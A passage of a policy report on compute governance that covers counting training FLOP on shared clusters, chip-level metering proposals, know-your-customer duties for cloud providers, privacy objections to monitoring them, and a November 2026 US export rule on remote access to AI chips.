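**Idle time** causes errors when the hours and the utilisation figure cover different periods. If a tenant rents 7,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips stand idle for a tenth of that time while engineers fix faults, and utilisation is 40 per cent while the job is running, the correct total is about 0.65 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Applying the 40 per cent to every billed hour would give 0.72 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Where tenants lend out reserved chips at night, the scheduler's record of what ran is a better basis for the count than the reservation.

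**Failed jobs** usually affect the count less. Developers save copies of a model during training so they can restart from the latest one after a fault. The hardware method includes the work lost since that copy, while the architecture method leaves it out if the developer counts only the tokens in the successful run. Meta had a GPU failure roughly every three hours while training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by about 1 per cent.

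**Abandoned work** can be much larger. A developer might train a model for ten days, dislike the result, go back to the copy from day zero and train for 20 days with different settings. If the developer used the whole example cluster, the final 20 days account for 0.68 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and all 30 days for 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Erben and colleagues would not count the first ten days. The Commission exempts experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, and the first ten days may well qualify.

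The operator can't settle this from its logs, because during those ten days nobody knew that the developer would abandon the work. A sensible rule would make the operator record every job and leave the developer to claim deductions afterwards. The developer could support a claim by producing the saved copy from which it trained the final model. If the developer had merged the abandoned version back into that model, the claim would fail.

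Detailed records become unwieldy on large clusters. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every half an hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips in use, utilisation and running time. This is reasonable for a cluster with one job, but averages for a whole shared site would hide how the compute was divided between jobs, which a regulator needs to check. The operator could instead report averages for each job.

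### Training over months, sites and providers

A developer can stop a run, resume it months later and move it to another data centre. The European threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the developer has to add up the compute used in every part of the run.

It also has to calculate each stage separately if the model changes size. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 50 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, expands it to 100 billion, and trains it on another 9 trillion. The two stages take 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> together. Using the final size for all 15 trillion tokens would give 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expanding a model this way saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, and they want regulators to take the saving into account. Their adjusted figure would measure what the model can probably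 do rather than the number of operations performed.

Usually only the developer has the information needed to count all of a workload's compute. A compute provider has billing records for its customers, but Ansari points out that these don't show what customers do on their own machines or with other providers. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which each provider would track customers' chip-hours and issue warnings when they reach certain fractions of a legal threshold. If a developer did 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training with each of three providers, its total would be 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But if warnings were set at half that threshold, none of the providers would issue one.

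A regulator could add up the providers' reports, but it would need to recognise the same customer and the same run across them. It would also have to avoid double counting, because a company that rents virtual machines and resells them might report the same chip-hours as the cloud company that owns the servers. Each report would therefore have to identify the developer, the chips and the times of use.

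Merged models raise the same problem. Suppose two teams start from a shared base model that took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, each use another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> on further training, and then merge their versions. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Adding up all the training compute behind each version would count the base twice and put the total above the threshold, at 14 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

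A European regulator would also have trouble getting the reports, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. The Commission can already demand information from the developer and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But cloud records can only confirm the work that a developer has disclosed, so accurate records from three providers wouldn't show whether the developer had also used a fourth.

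### When the developer misstates the split

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a developer that owns its data centre and declares that 20 per cent of its computing goes to training and 80 per cent to inference, when the whole site is actually working on one training run.

On the example cluster, the developer would declare about 0.21 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training for the month when it had done 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Counting the chips or checking the total running time wouldn't expose the lie, because the site's overall figures would be correct. There would also be no independent cloud company to ask.

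The inference formula offers one possible way to test a claim that chips were used for inference. If 8,000 H100s spent the month serving a dense model with 100 billion parameters at 10 per cent utilisation, they would have processed about 10 trillion tokens. A company that sold that much inference should have the customers and invoices to show for it. The company could claim it used the tokens internally, but if it used them as private training data, the Commission would count the computation that produced them towards the training total.

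Network connections could provide further evidence, since the chips in a single large run must exchange data constantly. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could admit to training and still hide the size of the run by presenting successive parts of it as several unrelated runs, each below the threshold.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each accelerator. It would sit on the path by which data enters and leaves the chip, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. It would count the operations that the chip performs and keep track of which other chips had supplied it with data. The count would work as follows:

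1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another chip, its processor attaches a list of counts. The list has one entry for each chip that could have influenced the data.
3. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own list. If both lists include the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
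4. When data leaves the cluster, the processor can attach a signed copy of the list. The sum of the entries is the largest amount of computation that could have contributed to that data.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, chip B would return a count of 3,000, and chip A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, chip A has entries of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B, for the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

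A developer could still hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model, restarting the machines and loading the model from outside the cluster as if it were ordinary data. The design therefore requires an explanation for large amounts of incoming data. An auditor could confirm that people had produced the data, or the system could refuse to accept it until a set time had passed. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by restarting repeatedly.

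This would make it much harder to pass off one run as several, but the count doesn't match the European definition exactly. It includes anything that could have influenced the result, even if it had no real effect. If the university in the example read a file that the training tenant had produced, the tenant's entire count would be added to the count for the university's simulation. The Commission counts discarded samples of private training data, but the list might miss them because a chip may never send them anywhere.

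Frequent changes of use would also cause problems. If the 1,000 night-shift chips kept one running count all day, the training tenant's count would include the serving tenant's operations every evening. To avoid this, the operator would have to restart the chips at each handover. A full restart with security checks would probably take longer than evicting a job does in Alibaba's system.

The bigger obstacle is that nobody has deployed such a system. According to Ansari, H100s already have counters for FLOP and data traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. They might be good enough for a cooperative cloud company, but not for an operator that wants to falsify the count. He cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would then take another four years to become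 widespread enough. Petrie and Aarne think modified network cards could be ready sooner, because an operator could fit them to existing machines.

### Capacity and accumulated computation

Some rules avoid having to attribute compute to a workload by measuring the cluster's capacity instead. Executive Order 14110 set a limit on cluster capacity, and the American rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chips' computing power in American export rules. Capacity is a rate, so an inspector can calculate it from the number and type of chips.

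Accumulated computation also depends on how long the chips run and how busy they are. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s running for 300 days, 10,000 running for 30 days or 100,000 running for three days could each train a model with 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A capacity limit of 5,000 chips would not cover the 1,000-chip cluster. It would cover a cluster of 10,000 chips even if they ran only weather simulations.

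A limit on accumulated computation treats all three training runs alike, even though a developer with 100,000 chips could finish before a regulator had read the notification and train another model the following week. The total is also normally counted per model, so a company could train 50 models with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each without crossing the European threshold.

An operator can still use its machines' capacity to show that a model is below the threshold, without records of individual jobs. At full peak speed, about 320 H100s would take a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 16-bit format, or about 160 in 8-bit format. A university with 100 H100s could therefore not cross the threshold on its own machines within a year, whatever it ran on them. A law could exempt it from detailed compute accounting on that basis, provided it didn't contribute to a larger run elsewhere or continue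 training a model someone else had started.

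## Dividing duties between operators, cloud providers and customers

A law about workloads has to give each duty to somebody who has the facts to carry it out. The customer has the best information, because they know what the computing job is for, but they also have the most to gain from misdescribing it. The cloud provider knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and the owner of the building may know only how much electricity the servers used.

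### What each party can see

| Arrangement | Building operator | Compute provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Lease, deliveries, visitors, power draw | Often none, because the customer owns the servers | Everything on its own servers |
| Bare metal | The same | Contract, bills, chip-hours, network layout and traffic | All the software, code and data |
| Infrastructure as a service | The same | All of the above, plus readings from inside the servers, such as how busy the chips are | Its own code and data |
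| Hosted model | The same | The model, the software and, unless it has arranged otherwise, prompts and outputs | Its own prompts, outputs and bill |

The same company can fill two of these roles. When the roles are separate, the building operator may lease space to a cloud company without knowing who that company's customers are. Such an operator would find it hard to meet a duty to report training, though it could report the site's power capacity.

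With bare metal, the customer installs all the software, so the provider can't easily read the chips' performance counters. But the provider still runs the network, as Heim and colleagues point out, and can measure how much data passes between servers.

Customers can give a false name or address, but they can't easily alter the number of chips on the bill, because the provider counts them. They can disguise a job's power use or network traffic, but usually only by running it less efficiently, which is expensive when the job costs tens of millions of dollars. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

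Cloud providers don't normally inspect their customers' code and data. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) reviews the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the cloud market. All three limit their own access to customers' data and encrypt it or let customers do so. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers keep the encryption keys.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing protects the data during that work by running the job in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud provider's staff can't read. NVIDIA's H100 has this feature. The provider still knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, so it can bill them, but it can't check whether the job used medical records or weather data.

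The same hardware could also help a regulator by letting a customer prove one fact, such as having run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules on money laundering, and they describe four roles for providers.

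As a **securer**, the provider protects models and data from theft. It already locks the building, updates the firmware and keeps tenants' networks apart, while customers control their own staff and passwords. These measures stop most opportunistic thieves but are almost certainly too weak against hackers working for a government.

As a **record keeper**, a cloud provider stores records of who rented which machines and when. It doesn't have to analyse the records or routinely send them to anyone. A regulator could ask for them after an incident to find out who had trained a harmful model.

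As a **verifier**, the provider checks what customers tell it. It might confirm who owns a company, or compare a customer's claim that a job is inference with the job's network traffic.

As an **enforcer**, a cloud provider refuses or limits service. It can easily close an account, but it generally can't block one model without looking at the customer's code or data. In the example cluster, the owner could cut off all the serving tenant's chips but might be unable to stop just one of several models running on them.

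Heim and colleagues want to keep the last two roles separate. A government might order a provider to cut off a customer based on intelligence the provider has never seen, and a discrepancy the provider finds might warrant only a question or a fine.

All four roles work less well when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as they often are in frontier AI. Both then gain from rapid AI development and from keeping quiet about a breach. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers.

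### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer duty obliges a company to establish who its customers are. Banks have had such duties for decades, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt them to cloud computing. Their scheme would cover customers whose total computation reached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train the largest models of the time. For those customers, a provider would have to:

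- verify the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it)
- ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it
- watch for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose
- keep records, and report customers that match a government's description of "high-risk".

Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because a customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first.

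Egan and Heim are less confident about checking the stated purpose, since both training and inference can need a lot of computing. Customers could also hide behind shell companies or split a job between providers. Providers could detect splitting by comparing customer lists, but American competition law may restrict this. They suggest official guidance on what the law allows and cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others.

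Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to split a training run among providers to avoid the threshold if it were set just above the largest existing models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much computation, so a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten large providers. This argument is weak for a run only slightly above the threshold, which a developer could divide between two providers.

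The banking precedent is mixed. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. By 2022, compliance with financial-crime rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year. A computing scheme should cost far less because it would cover far fewer customers, but it would probably need serious fines too.

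### The American proposal of January 2024

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed know-your-customer rules for American providers of infrastructure as a service. The rules would have required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer used. Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product* (2024) explains that providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers complied.

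A provider would also have had to report any case where it knew a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The department could have restricted or banned dealings with particular foreign customers or countries.

According to Lu, a reportable model was defined as one that met technical criteria and had capabilities that could help someone carry out malicious cyber activity, such as tricking people into revealing passwords. A provider might estimate a model's size from chip-hours, but chip-hours don't reveal its capabilities. Yet the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* notes that providers would have been responsible for deciding whether a customer's training qualified.

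The cluster's owner might have had to report the training run in the example if the tenant were foreign, but would have had no such duty for an American tenant training an identical model. Executive Order 14110 instead required American developers to report their own large runs, though Heim and colleagues point out that it included no way to verify those reports.

The public had until 29 April 2024 to comment, and the proposal imposed no duties in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks also rested on an order he had signed in January 2021. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI policies, still listed the rule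 as proposed but not enacted.

### Declarations, records or monitoring

A legislator could rely on what customers declare, on the records providers keep, or on active monitoring by providers, who would report to a regulator.

| Design | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer declarations | Forms for customers, and updates when their plans change | False, careless or outdated statements |
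| Provider records | Storage, and a common format so that a regulator can combine records | The records show how much computing a customer bought but not its purpose |
| Provider monitoring and reports | Technical staff, investigations and legal advice | Disguised jobs, false alarms, and providers that protect a valuable customer |

**Declarations** work best for facts only the customer knows. The training tenant in the example can say how large its model will be and whether it began the work on another company's machines. The serving tenant would declare inference and mention the 1,000 chips it gives up at night. The university would declare simulations, but a researcher might later fine-tune a small model without realising that the form needed updating. A dishonest tenant could lie, though a signed false statement would make the tenant easier to prosecute.

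Keeping usage records adds little extra work because providers already need them for billing. If the cluster's owner arranged for the training tenant to use the serving tenant's chips at night, the records would show that the training tenant used 152,000 chip-hours a day. If the serving tenant sublet those chips privately, the owner's bills would show only 144,000. This is a good reason to ask about subletting, as Egan and Heim recommend.

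Recorded computation also accumulates for customers who train nothing. If a provider applied a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to each customer's total and assumed 40 per cent utilisation for everyone, the training tenant would reach it after about 46 days, the serving tenant after 110 and the university after less than ten months. Counting only the most recent 90 days would keep the serving tenant and the university below the threshold, but a developer could then stay below it too by training slowly enough.

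**Monitoring** could detect the night shift even if nobody declared it, because 1,000 chips would start exchanging data with the training tenant's machines each evening. It could also raise false alarms, since a simulation on the university's 1,000 chips might need constant communication between servers, much as training does. The owner would then have to ask the university what it was running.

A provider that faced heavy fines for missing a training run, and none for a false alarm, would have reason to report every doubtful case. That would burden harmless customers and give the regulator more reports than it could investigate. If reporting risked losing the provider a large customer, it might report too little.

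The three designs can work together. Heim and colleagues outline a process in which customers who want enough hardware for a frontier model first declare what they will use it for. The provider then compares the declaration with its own readings and investigates when the result is unclear. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. In the example, the university could file a short declaration and face an occasional question, while the training tenant would have its run checked throughout. This division of work would be reasonable, provided the cluster's owner was independent of the training tenant.

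### Privacy and constitutional objections

Cloud customers store trade secrets and personal data on machines they don't own. If a government can make the owner inspect those files, it may learn things that would otherwise require a warrant. Lu examines this problem under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects free speech. Courts have not yet decided how either applies to compute monitoring, so much of her argument relies on comparisons with other technologies.

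The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not private companies acting for their own reasons. But a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent, and then the same limits apply. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for child sexual abuse material. The law required Google to report any such material it knew about but didn't require it to search.

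Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would probably have survived this test, because it covered only training that the provider knew about. A duty to inspect customers' code or data would be more vulnerable, because cloud companies don't currently do this and would struggle to show a business reason of their own for doing it.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether investigators need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has examined. If a provider's software flagged a training run, officials might therefore still need a warrant to look at the data behind it.

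The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked container, which courts have often protected. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing that encryption is more like writing in code, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a company's terms of service, so a provider can't rely on a contract clause to solve the problem.

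The First Amendment objection is that a reporting duty forces companies to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of duties to disclose plain commercial facts, such as a customer's name or the number of chips it rented. Lu expects them to be stricter about a duty to report whether a model could help criminals, because that is a judgement rather than a plain fact. The 2024 proposal was therefore most open to this objection in its requirement to report capabilities, which was also the information providers were least able to give.

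Lu also argues that the government can't make a cloud company write software to break its own encryption. Apple raised this objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a killer's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never settled the question. Some American courts have treated computer code as speech, and Lu says encryption code also expresses a company's public commitment to privacy. This is probably the most contestable part of her case, because companies advertise many features of their products, and other scholars reply that code which merely performs a function isn't protected speech. Her practical objection is stronger. Only a few customers train large models, so a way into every customer's data would be far too broad, and those few could add their own encryption.

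European courts have struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and American rules requiring cloud providers to report on European customers could meet similar resistance. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report a customer from an allied country to that country's government. They also note that data-protection law protects individuals more than companies, so records about a few large developers are less sensitive.

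### When usage records are not enough

The usual reply to these objections is that a regulator can learn a lot without reading anyone's files. Usage records can show who rented the chips, how many and for how long. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are not protected, because the caller reveals them to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute purchases similarly, and recommends that regulators limit themselves to such information.

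Billing records work well for applying a rule about the size of a training run. They don't help when a rule depends on content, as Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data did. Two tenants who rented the same chips for the same number of hours would get identical bills, even if one trained on DNA and the other on novels.

The legal argument weakens as the records become more detailed. Providers keep billing records regardless of regulation, but they might start logging the number formats each customer's chips use only because the law required it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical readings could reveal details of a customer's data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone-location history, even though the phone company already has it. A company's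 chip-hours reveal much less about anyone's private life, but the case shows that the government can't always obtain records without a warrant just because a business already holds them.

A regulator could demand logs from a developer that owns its data centre, but to check them it would need inspectors, an informant or measurements that the developer couldn't alter.

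## The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could still rent time on them in other countries, because American officials had long treated remote computing as a service outside export law. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips, as data centres there sold computing power to China.

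On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Department of Commerce, brought in a rule to restrict this trade. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately and the public comments afterwards. Its central provision, section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from certain countries.

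The licence requirement depends mostly on who the data centre's customers are and how much capacity they rent. Their workloads matter only for one exemption, which covers systems that recommend products or content.

Under the rule, suppliers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Shipments to American companies, or to companies with an American parent, are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule also tightens BIS's controls on factories that make chips for foreign designers and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

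### What triggers the licence requirement

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 when all of the following are true:

- The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
- The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a listed country.
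- The supplier has "knowledge" of this, which in export law includes being aware that it is highly probable.

The listed countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes. They include China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran.

TPP, or total processing performance, comes from the manufacturer's figures for a chip:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

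A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so the factor of two turns it into ordinary operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

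| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a fairly low limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s running for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly less than the European Union's threshold for a single model.

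The test applies equally to training and inference, so a data centre doesn't have to work out whether a reinforcement-learning job counts as training before it applies the rule. BIS says it worries that companies could use this much computing power to train or run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. Direct sales of most advanced chips to China face a presumption of denial, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent a chip than to buy it.

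National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, although other American rules might apply. This exclusion makes sense as export law, but it is odd if the rule is meant to limit what Chinese developers can train.

### Linked data centres and indirect customers

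An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole" (quoted in Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The link can be digital, so the buildings don't need a dedicated cable between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve covered companies from the rest.

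If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated, unconnected data centres, each would provide about 11 million TPP and none would need a licence for that amount, even though the company would have about 33 million in total. If the company then connected the three groups over the internet to run one job, the sites would arguably be linked from that moment, but the operators might not know about each other.

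It is also slightly unclear whether separate customers' TPP should be added together, though a cautious operator would do so. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would have 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million between them. Most of the lawyers' summaries refer to access for "companies", which suggests adding the two figures, but BIS's own explanation refers in one place to "an entity".

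The words "to or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers a data centre if its customer is from an unlisted country but trains models for a company from a listed one, helps to train them, or provides models to it. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia for its chatbot, and a Chinese bank accounts for 1 per cent of the use. The data centre provides almost 32 million TPP "for" a covered company if all the start-up's capacity counts, but about 0.3 million if only the bank's share does. Counting only the bank's share seems more sensible, but the data centre would then need to know how much the start-up sells to each of its customers.

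### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

A chip supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks should establish whether people or companies from a listed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. This test is broader than the licence trigger, which refers to headquarters, because BIS wants to catch companies that move their headquarters or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rule.

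If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, so a data centre with poor records can lose its next delivery of chips. The default is strict, as it is for a government aircraft whose operator can't show that a flight was public.

This pressure works best on data centres that are still growing. One that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to answer a supplier's questions, although its own duties continue. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence, even if the company suspected nothing.

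The data centre's operator may not have the facts either, since the owner of a colocation hall often doesn't know who its tenants' customers are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the licence requirement as covering anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, so an operator can be liable even if it played no part in importing the chips. American companies that run data centres abroad get no exception.

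### When the use changes after delivery

Ordinary export controls mostly apply when goods move, but Section 744.24 also applies when the chips stay in place and the customers change. American export regulations already define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as such a transfer, so whoever makes the switch needs a licence.

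Suppose the example cluster of 10,000 H100s is in Malaysia. The training tenant, a European company, leaves, and a Chinese company rents the same 6,000 chips. The chips haven't moved, but the data centre now provides about 95 million TPP to a covered company. The owner would need a licence even if it had bought the chips lawfully years earlier.

The same would happen if a Chinese group bought the European tenant. The staff, chips and training job might not change, but the tenant's ultimate parent would now be in a listed country. A data centre therefore has to check new customers and watch for takeovers of existing ones throughout their contracts.

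A supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted use will require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The warning makes it harder for an operator to claim ignorance of the rule. The duty still applies when a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own server, because suppliers can't use the exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content.

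Data centres that served covered companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This applies to services of "significant" volume. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

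It is less clear what an operator does wrong if it carries on as before, since it isn't importing chips or changing their use. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. The words "future export restrictions" suggest that the main sanction would be to stop the data centre from getting more American chips. That would hurt an expanding cloud company badly, but it might not deter an operator that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

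### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social networks use recommender systems to decide which products, videos or advertisements to show each user. A Chinese-owned shopping app with customers in Southeast Asia might need thousands of accelerators for this. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

The definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content on the basis of users' behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. A general-purpose language model that a shop used only to rank shoes would probably fail the design requirement, because its developer designed it for other things too. A purpose-built ranking system would fail the use requirement if its owner also used it to identify dissidents.

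The definition also excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A tool that ranks ten phones could qualify, but not if it also writes a paragraph about why the customer would like each one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets the exclusion to cover systems that incorporate generative models. On that reading, a recommender might lose the exemption if it used a language model internally to interpret product descriptions, even if it never showed users any generated text.

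The supplier, or whoever else makes the transfer, must also submit an online report to BIS. That company may have no direct knowledge of the workload. The company running the shopping app knows what its programs do, the data centre knows how many chips that company rents, and a chip supplier knows only what the data centre has told it. The supplier would have to rely on a declaration from the data centre, and the data centre on one from the app company, unless someone could check the workload itself. Whether measurements can distinguish a recommender from a generative model is a separate technical question.

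The word "exclusively" is hardest to interpret when a customer runs several kinds of workload. Suppose the shopping company rents 2,000 H100s for recommendations and another 100 for a customer-service chatbot. If the exemption removes only the recommender's chips from the count, the remaining 100 have 1.6 million TPP and no licence is needed. If the exemption applies only when all of the company's access is for recommendations, all 2,100 chips count, at 33 million TPP. The published summaries can support either reading. Holland & Knight describe an exemption for computing that a data centre provides exclusively for recommenders, which fits the first reading. WilmerHale describe one for data centres that provide computing "only" for recommenders, which is closer to the second.

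If the company changed the workload on the same chips, the legal position would be clearer but the change would be harder to detect. If demand for shopping fell at night and the company used 1,000 of its recommender chips to fine-tune a language model, those chips alone would provide nearly 16 million TPP for a use outside the exemption. Somebody would then need a licence, even though the customer, the contract and the hardware would stay the same.

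This is the only part of section 744.24 that depends on the workload itself. BIS has kept the problem of verifying workloads small by limiting it to one type of program and by requiring companies that claim the exemption to prove what they run. Companies that can't prove it can still rent fewer than 758 H100s or apply for a licence.

### The older test of a primary user

BIS also relies on a control from October 2023, section 744.23(a)(3), which requires a licence to export advanced chips when the export is "for an entity" from a listed country. BIS explains in the new rule that this phrase covers a company that bought the chips directly or indirectly. It also covers the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre's capacity, meaning one that uses more than 50 per cent of the total compute.

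This older test looks at the customer's share of the data centre. Section 744.24 looks at the amount of capacity, so the two can give opposite results:

| Covered company's share of the site | H100s | Aggregate TPP | New test (over 12 million) | Older test (over 50 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent of a 10,000-chip site | 700 | 11 million | No licence | No licence |
| 49 per cent of a 10,000-chip site | 4,900 | 78 million | Licence | No licence |
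| 60 per cent of a 10,000-chip site | 6,000 | 95 million | Licence | Licence |
| 60 per cent of a 1,000-chip site | 600 | 9.5 million | No licence | Licence |

The tenant with 49 per cent of the large site has about eight times as much computing power as the one with 60 per cent of the small site. The newer test is therefore clearly better for limiting what Chinese developers can train. The share test is better suited to finding the real buyer of the chips, because if one Chinese company uses most of a data centre, the owner who built it may be little more than a purchasing agent.

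An operator can also escape the share test without reducing the Chinese company's capacity. If the owner of the small site added 300 chips for other customers, the tenant's 600 chips would fall from 60 to 46 per cent of the total. Adding customers does not change the result under the newer test.

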